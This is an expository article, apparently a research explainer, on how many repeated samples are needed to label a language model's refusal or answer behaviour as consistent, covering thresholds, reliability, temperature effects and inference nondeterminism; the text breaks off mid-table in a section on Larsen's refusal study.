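# How Many Samples Make a Reliable Ground Truth for the Consistency of a Model's Behavior

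## Consistency labels and the self-prediction tests that rely on them

A consistency label classifies a language model's behavior as "consistent" or "variable" across repeated runs of the same question. Researchers sort the responses into categories, then apply a rule to decide the label. Many use the labels in tests of self-knowledge, where a model predicts its own behavior and its predictions are scored against the labels.

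Suppose a researcher sends a model the same request for help with picking a lock in ten fresh conversations, and the model refuses eight times and answers twice. Published rules differ on whether this counts as consistent. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put multiple-choice questions to models ten times each and required at least nine identical answers, so eight would fail. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, called a prompt unstable when fewer than 80 percent of the responses fell into one category, so eight out of ten would pass. Larsen also counted "flips", meaning prompts with any change of category, which would include the lock-picking request.

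Mixed results like this are fairly common. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models, and 18 to 28 percent of them flipped, depending on the model. Larger models seem steadier, at least on multiple-choice questions, where Pinhanez and colleagues found that models of 50 to 80 billion parameters met the nine-in-ten rule on 87 to 99 percent of items. The evidence on refusals is less clear. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) measured 87 to 89 percent consistency for two Claude models and 75 percent for GPT-5.2, but it compared paraphrases of a request, so those figures reflect both wording and chance.

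### How a model produces a response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

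Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software samples each token. In the textbook's example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, while very high temperatures make the four words almost equally likely. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of sampling.

Most of this randomness only changes the phrasing, but it changes the behavior when an early token largely determines the rest of the reply. A reply that opens with "Sorry" will usually go on to refuse, and one that opens with "Sure" will usually go on to help. If openings like "Sorry" have a combined probability of 0.8, roughly eight runs in ten will end in a refusal. More exactly, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and the probability of refusing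 is the sum of these products over every response that counts as a refusal. There are too many such responses to add up, so researchers estimate the probability by running the model repeatedly and counting the refusals.

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The runs differed because the server's load varied. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which can slightly change the results and therefore which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions,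 all 1,000 texts were identical. The 80 distinct texts may still count as the same behavior. A grader (the program, model or person that sorts responses into categories) looking for refusals would presumably have put them all in the same category.

The grader can also add variation. Larsen found that the grading model assigned mixed labels on 9 of 154 prompts where one model had given five byte-identical responses.

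### Behavior rates, measured rates and labels

An *item* is one situation or question put to the model, such as the lock-picking request, and a *sample* is one fresh run of the model on that item. The *behavior rate*, p, is the share of samples that would show a given behavior if sampling went on forever under stated conditions, including the temperature and any instructions that precede the request. Although p has a definite value, researchers can observe only the *measured rate*, which is the number of samples with the behavior divided by the total number of samples. For the lock-picking request, the measured rate is 8/10 = 0.8.

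A measured rate of 0.8 fits quite different values of p. If the samples are independent, the binomial formula puts the chance of exactly eight refusals in ten at 30 percent when p is 0.8, 12 percent when p is 0.6 and 7 percent when p is 0.95. So the same result could have come from a model that refuses only slightly more often than not, or from one that almost always refuses.

The *consistency label* is the verdict that a stated rule assigns to the item, and it is subject to this same uncertainty. *Label noise* is the difference between the labels a study assigns and those that unlimited sampling would give under the same rule. Under the nine-in-ten rule, unlimited sampling would label an item with p = 0.8 "variable", since only 80 percent of the responses agree. But 38 percent of ten-sample batches from the same model would contain nine or ten refusals and so receive the label "consistent".

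### Self-prediction and introspection

In a self-prediction test, a researcher asks a model how it would behave in a situation and compares the answer with its actual behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about properties of a hypothetical response, such as its second character or whether it would favor the wealth-seeking option. They then ran the original prompt in a separate context so that the prediction could not influence the behavior. Gondil used a similar procedure for refusals. The model predicted whether it would refuse a request and gave its confidence, then received the request in a fresh context. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, instead asked models to estimate how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pushback, and compared the estimates with measured rates.

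Introspection is a stronger notion, and researchers define it in different ways. For Binder and colleagues, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to the first model's training data does not. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the word only for self-reports that match behavior and are also causally grounded in it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats predicting one's own outputs as self-modeling, and argues that doing so successfully does not demonstrate explicit awareness of one's own processing. A model could also predict itself correctly just by knowing how AI assistants tend to behave, so Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" for comparison. A good self-prediction score is therefore weak evidence of introspection on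 its own. But the first two definitions both require an accurate report, and researchers can only judge accuracy against measured behavior.

In the simplest self-prediction test, the score is the share of items on which the model's prediction matches the label. A mismatch may mean that the model was wrong about itself or that the label was wrong, and the score alone can't show which. Labels are often based on very few samples. A single run can show what a model did, but not how consistently it does it. Binder and colleagues used one run at temperature zero for their main accuracy scores and 20 runs at temperature 1 to compare whole distributions of behavior. Gondil computed refusal rates from each request and two paraphrases of it.

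### A study of 200 borderline requests

In an invented study, researchers ask a model directly about its consistency. They collect 200 borderline requests that the model might reasonably either refuse or fulfill. They run the model ten times on each request, and a grader classifies every response as refusal or compliance. They then use the nine-in-ten rule to label each request "consistent" or "variable". In a separate context, they show the model the request and ask whether it would respond the same way every time. A "yes" is correct if the label is "consistent", and a "no" is correct if it is "variable".

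To see what the labels are worth, suppose the true behavior rates are known and take only three values.

| Requests | Behavior rate (refusal) | Label under unlimited sampling | Chance that ten samples give the other label | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | consistent | 9% | 9 |
| 60 | 0.80 | variable | 38% | 23 |
| 40 | 0.05 | consistent | 9% | 3 |

About 35 of the 200 labels are wrong. A model that knew its own behavior rates exactly and applied the nine-in-ten rule to them would predict all 200 correctly but score about 83 percent against these labels. Someone who read that score without the table might conclude that the model misjudges itself on one request in six. Blandfort and Pawar guard against this misreading by estimating, for each model and evaluation, the best correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured rates.

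The question is also stricter than the rule. A model that refuses 95 times in 100 does not respond the same way *every* time, but if it took the question literally and answered "no", it would be marked wrong.

### Reliability and validity

The statistics of testing offer a standard way to say how noisy a set of measurements is. Write each item's measured rate X as a true value T plus an error E, where T is the behavior rate and E is whatever the luck of the draw added or took away. If the errors average out to zero for every item, the variance of the measured rates across items splits into two parts:

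Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the true variance as a share of the observed variance, Var(T) / Var(X). It runs from 0, when all the observed differences between items are noise, to 1, when all of them are real. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, uses the same definition for benchmark scores, but compares models instead of items.

The behavior rates of the 200 requests have a mean of 0.725 and a variance of 0.118. A single sample, coded 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance, has an error variance of p(1 − p), where p is the request's behavior rate. This error variance averages 0.081 over the 200 requests, so the reliability of one sample per request is 0.118 / (0.118 + 0.081), or 0.59. Averaging ten samples per request divides the error variance by ten and raises the reliability to 0.94.

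That reliability is high by most standards, yet 35 labels are still wrong. Most of the variance comes from the difference between requests the model nearly always refuses and those it nearly always fulfills, and the measured rates separate these two groups. Applying the nine-in-ten rule means separating 0.80 from 0.95, which is much harder. Reliability is also a property of a set of items, not of any single item. If all 200 requests had a behavior rate of 0.95, the reliability would be zero however many samples the researchers took, because there would be no real differences to detect.

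The single error term E combines everything that could have gone differently, including the wording of the request and the grader's judgment. Generalizability theory estimates each source of error separately. It developed from *Theory of Generalizability*, in which Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) redefined reliability as how well one can generalize from a single observation to all the observations one might have made. According to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, most researchers trace the theory to a 1972 monograph that grew out of this 1960s work. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies the theory to language models' preferences.

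High reliability does not guarantee validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it claims to capture. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. Similarly, a grader may label every half-answer a "refusal" with complete regularity, and more samples will not reveal that a different definition of "refusal" would change the labels. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, 17.8 percent of prompts flipped on average across the four models, compared with 11.4 percent when partial answers counted as refusals.

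Temperature raises the same problem. Larsen measured flips in Llama 3.1 8B on 5.1 percent of prompts at temperature zero and 23.6 percent at temperature 1, with five runs per prompt at each setting. Labels from temperature zero would be easy to reproduce, but they would describe the wrong conditions for a product that runs the model at temperature 1.

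## Deciding what "consistent" should mean

Changing the definition of "consistent" can change an item's label even if the model's outputs stay the same. A full definition states the conditions the label covers, the measure of agreement, the behavior categories and the threshold. Researchers should settle these before sampling because the conditions determine which samples to collect. Settling them early also prevents researchers from seeing the results and then picking the definition that suits them.

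### One wording or all reasonable wordings

A user could ask "How do I pick a lock?" or "Explain how to pick a lock." A consistency label can describe how the model behaves on the first sentence only, or on the request however people phrase it. The second kind of label is more useful but harder to support.

In generalizability theory, the wording is a *facet*, a condition of measurement that could have been different. A facet is *fixed* if the researcher wants conclusions only about the conditions in the study, and *random* if those conditions stand in for a larger pool. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) uses the example of essays that two raters scored on eight scales. If a repeat of the study would use new raters but the same scales, the raters are random and the scales are fixed. Likewise, the wording is random if a repeat could use different sentences.

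Treating a facet as fixed raises the reliability but narrows the claim. In the invented study of 200 requests, the behavior rates had a variance of 0.118, and ten samples per request gave a reliability of 0.94. Suppose each request had only one wording, and 0.030 of that variance came from the choice of wording. If the labels are meant to cover only those wordings, the 0.030 counts as real differences between requests, and the reliability is still 0.94. If the labels are meant to cover all reasonable wordings, the 0.030 counts as error, and the reliability falls to 0.088 / 0.126, or 0.70. Taking 100 samples per request would raise it only to 0.74, because all 100 would share the same wording.

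Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. His example is an organization that claims its essay scoring is reliable because two raters agreed closely in many separate analyses, each with a single essay prompt. Each analysis mixes the writer's general ability with their reaction to that prompt, so averaging the analyses doesn't remove the error.

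The investigator must decide which wordings belong in the pool, as Brennan (1992) stresses in *Generalizability Theory*. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, make the same point about how much weight each wording gets. A natural weighting would require a model of how typical users ask, so they gave equal weight to six question forms (three templates, each with the two options in both orders). They warn that other weightings can lead to different conclusions.

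The wordings have to ask the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires them to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. "How do I pick the lock on my own front door?" would not qualify, because it adds a reason to help. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calls such changes "meaning drift" and warns that researchers can mistake them for inconsistency in the model.

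Even careful paraphrases change some answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70 to 85 percent of questions. The effect can look much smaller when averaged. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the responses of 42 models to 30 prompts and four paraphrases of each. The similarity between responses averaged 0.821 within a prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases. But an average like this can hide a minority of items whose answers depend on the wording, and a study that used only one wording would mislabel those items.

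Temperature is usually better treated as fixed. Messing compares it to a "dose", which a researcher sets on purpose instead of drawing from a pool. Larsen's main index pools runs from four temperatures, so it describes behavior under an equal mix of the four, which few products would use.

In a self-prediction test, the range of wordings the label covers should depend on the question put to the model. If the researchers show the model the exact request, the label should cover that one wording. If they only describe the kind of situation, as Blandfort and Pawar did in some of their questions, the label should cover many wordings.

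### Measures of agreement

*Mode share* is the share of samples in the most common category. As the number of samples grows, it approaches the chance that a new sample shows the model's most common behavior. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) uses the complement, the chance that a new sample shows any other behavior.

*Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two fresh samples fall in the same category. If the categories have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of their squares, p₁² + p₂² + … For a 9-1 split, that is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) rescales this measure for agents that succeed or fail at a task. Its "outcome consistency" is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. This is one less than twice the pairwise agreement, so an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0 instead of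 0.5.

*Entropy*, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures in bits how uncertain the next sample is. It is 0 when the behavior is certain and log₂ k when k categories are equally likely. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses entropy to check how consistently models take sides on moral questions.

The last measure only records whether the samples contain *at least one flip*, meaning any change of category.

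| Measure | 10-0 | 9-1 | 7-3 | 5-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode share | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise agreement | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| At least one flip | no | yes | yes | yes |

These values treat each split as the model's true probabilities, which ten samples only approximate. The flip measure has a more basic problem because it gives the same result for a 9-1 split as for a 5-5 split. Its result also depends on how many samples the researcher takes, since a model that refuses 99 percent of the time will eventually comply.

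With two categories, the other three measures always rank items in the same order, so a mode share of 0.90 is the same cutoff as a pairwise agreement of 0.82. With three or more categories, the rankings can differ. A 6-2-2 split has a higher mode share than a 5-5-0 split (0.6 against 0.5) but lower pairwise agreement (0.44 against 0.50) and higher entropy (1.37 bits against 1). Mode share is probably the best default because it is easy to explain. Pairwise agreement fits better when the question is whether two people with the same request get the same treatment.

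Entropy is useful when wordings differ. A model might always refuse one wording of a request and always comply with another. Its responses to either wording alone would be labeled "consistent", but pooling five responses to each gives a 5-5 split and the label "variable". A second model that refuses half the time on both wordings has the same pooled split, so none of the four measures can distinguish the two models using only the pooled responses.

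Scherrer and colleagues separate them using the average entropy within each wording and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities for each wording lie from their average. With equally weighted wordings, the two add up to the pooled entropy. The first model has 0 bits within wordings and 1 bit between them, and the second has 1 and 0. Both patterns occurred among the 28 models in their survey, even on moral questions with an obvious answer. Several small OpenAI models had low entropy within each wording but changed their answers with the question form, while some small Google and BigScience models had high entropy whatever the form. When a model's answer to an item changes only with the wording, "depends on the wording" is a more informative label than "consistent" or "variable".

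Rabanser and colleagues also treat repeated runs and rewordings separately, but they measure robustness to rewording as the ratio of accuracy on paraphrases to accuracy on the original prompts. An agent that solved one half of the tasks only in the original wording and the other half only in the paraphrases would get a perfect score.

### Behavior categories

Splitting a category into finer ones can make an item look more variable but never less. In one of Larsen's examples, a model received a request for a copyrighted passage 20 times, and the grader counted 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers. With three categories, the mode share is 0.50. Merging the partial answers with the refusals raises it to 0.85, which meets his 0.80 threshold for "stable". Merging them with the full answers instead leaves it at 0.50.

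Counting outputs as the same only when their text is identical is the strictest standard, and usually the wrong one. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times at temperature zero on multiple-choice tasks. When asked to choose the humorous edit of a band or film name, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 95.2 percent of the questions, but it never produced ten identical texts. If the label is about decisions, nearly all of these questions are consistent. On college mathematics, GPT-4o again never produced ten identical texts, but it gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 50 percent of the questions. Variation in the text is therefore a poor guide to variation in the decision.

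An agent's consistency can be judged by its outcomes or by the actions it takes to reach them. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counts a task as consistent if the agent's runs contain at most two distinct sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they contain four or more. An agent that always finds the right answer but takes a different sequence of actions each time would be inconsistent under this rule. The rule may be reasonable for an auditor who has to check every step, but someone who only uses the answers would want a label based on outcomes.

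The self-prediction question has to use the same categories as the grader. If a model predicts "I would refuse" and then gives a partial answer, its score depends on a grading rule it may never have been given.

### The threshold

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) chose a nine-in-ten rule because they wanted a model to be as dependable as an oracle that answers correctly 99 percent of the time. They calculated that such an oracle would practically always give at least nine correct answers in ten. They rejected a six-in-ten rule because it corresponds to an oracle that is only 93 percent accurate, and a ten-in-ten rule because it requires more than 99.99 percent accuracy.

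This shows that a model at 99 percent will pass the rule, but a model with a lower rate can pass too. By the binomial formula, an item with a behavior rate of 0.90 passes 74 percent of the time. The rule also leaves unclear whether the target is 90 or 99 percent, and with unlimited sampling, an item at 0.90 would meet the first standard and fail the second. It is better to state the threshold as a long-run mode share and then decide separately how many samples are needed to check it.

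The right threshold depends on how serious the exceptions are. With a threshold of 0.90, a model that "consistently refuses" may still help one person in ten. That could be acceptable in a description of a chatbot's habits, but not for requests about dangerous weapons. The choice of threshold can also change the results substantially. In Larsen's data, the share of unstable prompts for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.2 percent at a threshold of 0.70 to 10.4 percent at 0.80 and 17.6 percent at 0.90.

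A threshold far from most items' true values produces fewer wrong labels, but the labels may no longer distinguish between items. In the invented study, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 would cut the expected number of wrong labels from 35 to about 7, and all 200 requests would then be truly "consistent". Medical statisticians have long dealt with similar choices. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* contrasts cutpoints that researchers specify in advance with those they pick after trying several, such as the one with the smallest p-value.

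### Opposite behaviors with equal consistency

A model that refuses a request 95 percent of the time and one that refuses it 5 percent of the time are equally consistent. With two categories, the mode share is

max(p, 1 − p) = 0.5 + |p − 0.5|

This gives behavior rates of p and 1 − p the same value, so 0.05 is treated the same as 0.95, and 0.20 the same as 0.80. Pairwise agreement and entropy do this too. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that choose between equally good actions. Even if the agreement between repeated trials is known exactly, it cannot distinguish a success rate of p from one of 1 − p.

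A consistent answer can therefore still be wrong. At temperature 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B met the nine-in-ten rule of Pinhanez and colleagues on 98 percent of benchmark questions, but on 18 percent of all questions its consistent answer was wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that 60 percent of all errors were in answers with high agreement. Low-agreement answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong, but there were far fewer of them. The link between agreement and success can disappear where failure is common. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a small Qwen model never solved 31 of 50 airline customer-service tasks, and its actions agreed across runs about as much on those tasks as on the ones it sometimes solved.

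Folding also lowers reliability in the invented study. The measured rates had a reliability of 0.94 largely because of the gap between the requests near 0.95 and those near 0.05, and folding merges these two groups. The true mode shares are then 0.95 for 140 requests and 0.80 for 60, with a variance of only 0.0047. With ten samples per request, the error variance is about 0.008, so the reliability of the mode shares is roughly 0.37. The same 2,000 responses can therefore be used to rank the requests very well by how often the model refuses, but only poorly by how consistent it is.

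A self-prediction score can hide the same gap. Suppose a model predicts that it will always refuse the first 160 requests and never refuse the other 40. Its predictions correlate with the true behavior rates at 0.98. But they imply perfect consistency on all 200 requests, so they don't show that it knows which ones vary. To test knowledge of consistency, researchers need to fold the predicted rates too and compare them with the folded measurements.

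Researchers can at least record which way a model is consistent by using three labels, such as "consistently refuses", "consistently complies" and "variable". The results are then easier to interpret, but the line between consistent and variable is just as hard to measure.

### Keeping the rates or assigning labels

A model that refuses a request 70 percent of the time, month after month, is variable under most rules, but its refusal rate is very predictable. In about 95 percent of batches of 1,000 independent samples, it would refuse between 672 and 728 times. If the model answered "I would refuse about 70 percent of the time," it would be accurate, but a test with only two labels would give that answer the same credit as one that said only that its behavior varied.

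*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) makes the general case against cutting a quantity into two classes. It simulates 50 observations of two related variables with a correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable at its median reduced the correlation to 0.21, which was no longer statistically significant, and splitting both reduced it to 0.06. Cutting also distorts comparisons between individual cases. Under a 0.90 threshold, items with mode shares of 0.89 and 0.91 get different labels, while items at 0.91 and 1.00 get the same one.

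MacCallum and colleagues consider two arguments that could justify a cut. One is that the underlying quantity really has two classes, so the cut only removes error. Larsen's refusal results give little support for this. The share of unstable prompts rose gradually as he raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90. If the prompts had formed two well-separated groups, the share would have barely changed over some range of thresholds.

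The other is that the cut brings some benefit that compensates for the lost information. Labels are useful in practice because someone deciding whether to deploy a model, or which requests to send to a human reviewer, eventually needs a yes or a no. Under the REMARK guidance, categories are required for decisions but unnecessary for statistical analysis. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of coronary care, goes further, arguing that thresholds set in advance can make results more stable and easier to use when there are few outcomes to analyze. That argument is weaker for language models, since extra samples are usually much cheaper than extra patients.

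Labels also match how people talk about behavior ("it always refuses that"), and a yes-or-no question is easy to ask a model. But researchers can also ask for numbers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asks models to predict the probability that they will choose each of two actions in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Blandfort and Pawar scored predicted rates by their correlation with the measured rates and by their average absolute error, without using a threshold.

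For most studies, it makes sense to analyze the rates and assign labels only at the end, for readers who need them. Researchers should also publish the number of responses in each category for every wording of every item. Others can then merge categories or move the threshold without rerunning the model, which its developer may have withdrawn by then.

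## Setting the temperature and separating the model's variation from other noise

Changing only the temperature can change an item's label, so a request labeled variable at temperature 1 may be labeled consistent at 0.3. Repeated runs also differ for reasons unrelated to sampling, such as server load or grading mistakes, and a label is hard to interpret until researchers know how much of the variation these cause.

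### Temperature and single-token answers

Suppose a model answers a question with one token, either "yes" or "no", and gives the two tokens the scores a and b. The software divides both scores by the temperature T, exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of "yes" is then

p = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a/T), and writing d for the difference a − b, gives

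p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

This is the logistic function of d/T. At temperature 1, d is the log-odds of "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), and halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. When d is 1, the behavior rate is 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.97 at 0.3. With a threshold of 0.90, the item is variable at the first two temperatures and consistent at the third. The label changes when d/T equals ln 9 (about 2.2), which happens at a temperature of 0.46 for this item.

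If each of the 200 requests in the invented study were a single-token decision at temperature 1, then by the same arithmetic, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the 60 requests at 0.80 to 0.94, making all 200 truly "consistent".

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 changes the label of every two-option item whose rate at temperature 1 lies between 0.66 and 0.90. The number of such items varies by model. The multiple-choice questions of Pinhanez and colleagues come close to the single-token case, since the answer is one letter. Llama 3 8B Instruct met their nine-in-ten rule on 79 percent of questions at temperature 0.3, 62 percent at 0.7 and 50 percent at 1. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 98, 96 and 94 percent, so temperature mattered much less.

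With more than two options, the rate depends on all the scores. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that chooses among four actions. Looking up the order has a score of 2.5, and the runner-up has 1.35. If these were the only two actions, the agent would look up the order 91 percent of the time at temperature 0.5. With all four, it does so 87 percent of the time, which is below a 90 percent threshold.

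Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a cutoff and discards the rest. Near the cutoff, a small difference in probability can change the result abruptly. With a cutoff of 0.95, an answer with a probability of 0.96 becomes certain, because its token reaches the cutoff alone, while an answer at 0.94 stays at 0.94. Studies should therefore report the cutoff along with the temperature. Larsen turned top-p off, and Moonshot AI fixes it at 0.95 for its model Kimi K2.6.

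### Long answers and reasoning models

The formula describes a choice between two tokens, but a behavior such as refusing can be expressed in many different texts. Temperature acts on each token separately, which can change the balance between behaviors in unexpected ways. Suppose a model opens its reply with "Sure" 40 percent of the time, "Sorry" 30 percent and "Unfortunately" 30 percent, and this first word determines whether it helps or refuses.

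| Temperature | "Sure" | Each refusing opening | Actual refusal rate | Rate the two-option formula would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The model usually refuses at temperature 1 but always helps at temperature 0, because "Sure" is the most probable first token and the probability of refusing is split among several others. A researcher who sampled only at temperature 0 would call the model consistent and mistake helping for its usual behavior.

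The formula is even less useful for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final answer may be almost certain. The probability of the answer token then measures how firmly the answer follows from that one chain of thought, but doesn't measure well how often a new chain would reach the same answer. Messing adds that temperature zero can lock a long reasoning trace into early tokens that don't reflect the broader distribution of answers.

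Reasoning models also need a token limit high enough to let them finish their answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on and a 256-token limit per response. The reasoning used up the whole limit, so the average answer length was zero. A grader looking for refusals in such output would be labeling unfinished reasoning. Studies should report what share of responses hit the limit, especially when the limit is fairly low, like Larsen's 512 tokens.

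For anything longer than a single token, then, a rate measured at one temperature can't be converted to another. Researchers have to sample again.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Researchers should normally sample at the temperature of the product they want to describe. Many recent models don't allow any other setting. For example, Moonshot AI doesn't let users change the temperature of Kimi K2.6. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows the API rejecting a temperature of 0.1 for GPT-5 nano because the model supports only the default of 1.

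Other services accept the request but ignore the setting. The documentation for Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* describes this behavior for custom temperatures, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes it for Anthropic's model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Ignoring the setting is riskier than returning an error, because a researcher could publish "temperature zero" labels that describe the model's behavior at the default temperature. One check is to ask for a random number between 1 and 100 in 20 fresh conversations at temperature zero. If the numbers vary widely, the setting probably has no effect.

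Even where the temperature setting works, changing it may affect more than randomness. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

When the temperature is fixed, it makes sense to sample at the default and state that the labels apply only at that setting. The report should give the exact model version and the dates of the runs, because the provider can change the default later. Researchers usually can't use token probabilities in place of repeated sampling either. According to an OpenAI error message quoted by a user in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support them.

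A further problem with self-prediction tests is that the model may not know its temperature. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model has no direct access to the setting. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. With a more explicit prompt, it correctly inferred a low temperature from the style of its own responses, but it failed when the temperature was high. An item with log-odds of 1 is consistent at a temperature of 0.3 and variable at a temperature of 1, so a model asked whether it would "respond the same way every time" can't answer correctly without knowing the temperature. The question should give the temperature or at least include the phrase "under your default settings".

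### Variation at temperature zero

Temperature zero hides variation because it keeps only the sign of the log-odds. A model that says "yes" 51 percent of the time at temperature 1 says "yes" every time at zero, and so does a model that says it 99 percent of the time. But the first model is close to even odds, so a small change in the prompt or software could reverse its answer.

The outputs can also differ at temperature zero, as the 80 distinct texts about Richard Feynman showed. This happens because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In an example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 10²⁰, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's token scores depend on many long sums. When a server handles many requests at once, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself. When there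 are few requests, the server may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much responses at temperature zero vary with hardware and batch size (the number of requests processed together). They ran four models on 12 setups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, over 90 percent of one reasoning model's responses to a set of math problems diverged between setups. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, only 2.2 percent did. In one case, the most likely token on one setup, with a probability of 49.75 percent, came second on another by 0.01 percentage points.

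Most of these divergences probably didn't change the final answer. The model's accuracy on those problems had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the setups, compared with 9 points on a harder competition with 30 problems. Individual items may still have been unstable even where the standard deviation was small, because an item that changes from right to wrong can cancel out one that changes from wrong to right.

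Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines argues that changes in batch size cause it instead, since repeating the same operation on the same batch gives identical results. If Thinking Machines is right, a researcher with a private server can get identical texts by sending identical batches, but a customer of a shared service can't, because other people's requests change the batch.

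The software can also affect the output. Verma found that switching only the program that computes attention, one step of the model's calculation, changed the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Studies should therefore report the software and its version, as well as the number format and hardware.

Exact reproducibility is possible but slows the model down. In Thinking Machines' test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses with standard software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version. Running in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. They recommend it for studies that rely on a single run at temperature zero, but prefer repeated sampling at a higher temperature if researchers have the resources. Repeated sampling is clearly better for consistency labels, because a deterministic setup guarantees the same response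 each time, but that response may be unrepresentative.

Whether numerical variation counts as noise depends on the purpose of the label. Users of a hosted chatbot experience this variation, so it belongs in the behavior rate, and researchers should spread their runs over different hours and days to capture it. Someone comparing two models' weights would want to exclude it. Agents have other sources of variation, such as web pages and databases that change between runs. For these, Hydari and Iqbal suggest using snapshots or recorded tool outputs.

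### Larsen's study of refusals

Larsen's study, revised in October 2026, measures several of these sources on the same responses. It used 876 harmful requests from two public collections and four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request at four temperatures with five random seeds, which gave 70,080 responses. A seed is the starting point for the software's random numbers, and reusing one can reproduce the same response, so each new sample needs a new seed. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded every response as a refusal, partial answer or full answer.

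The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one flip in the five runs at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
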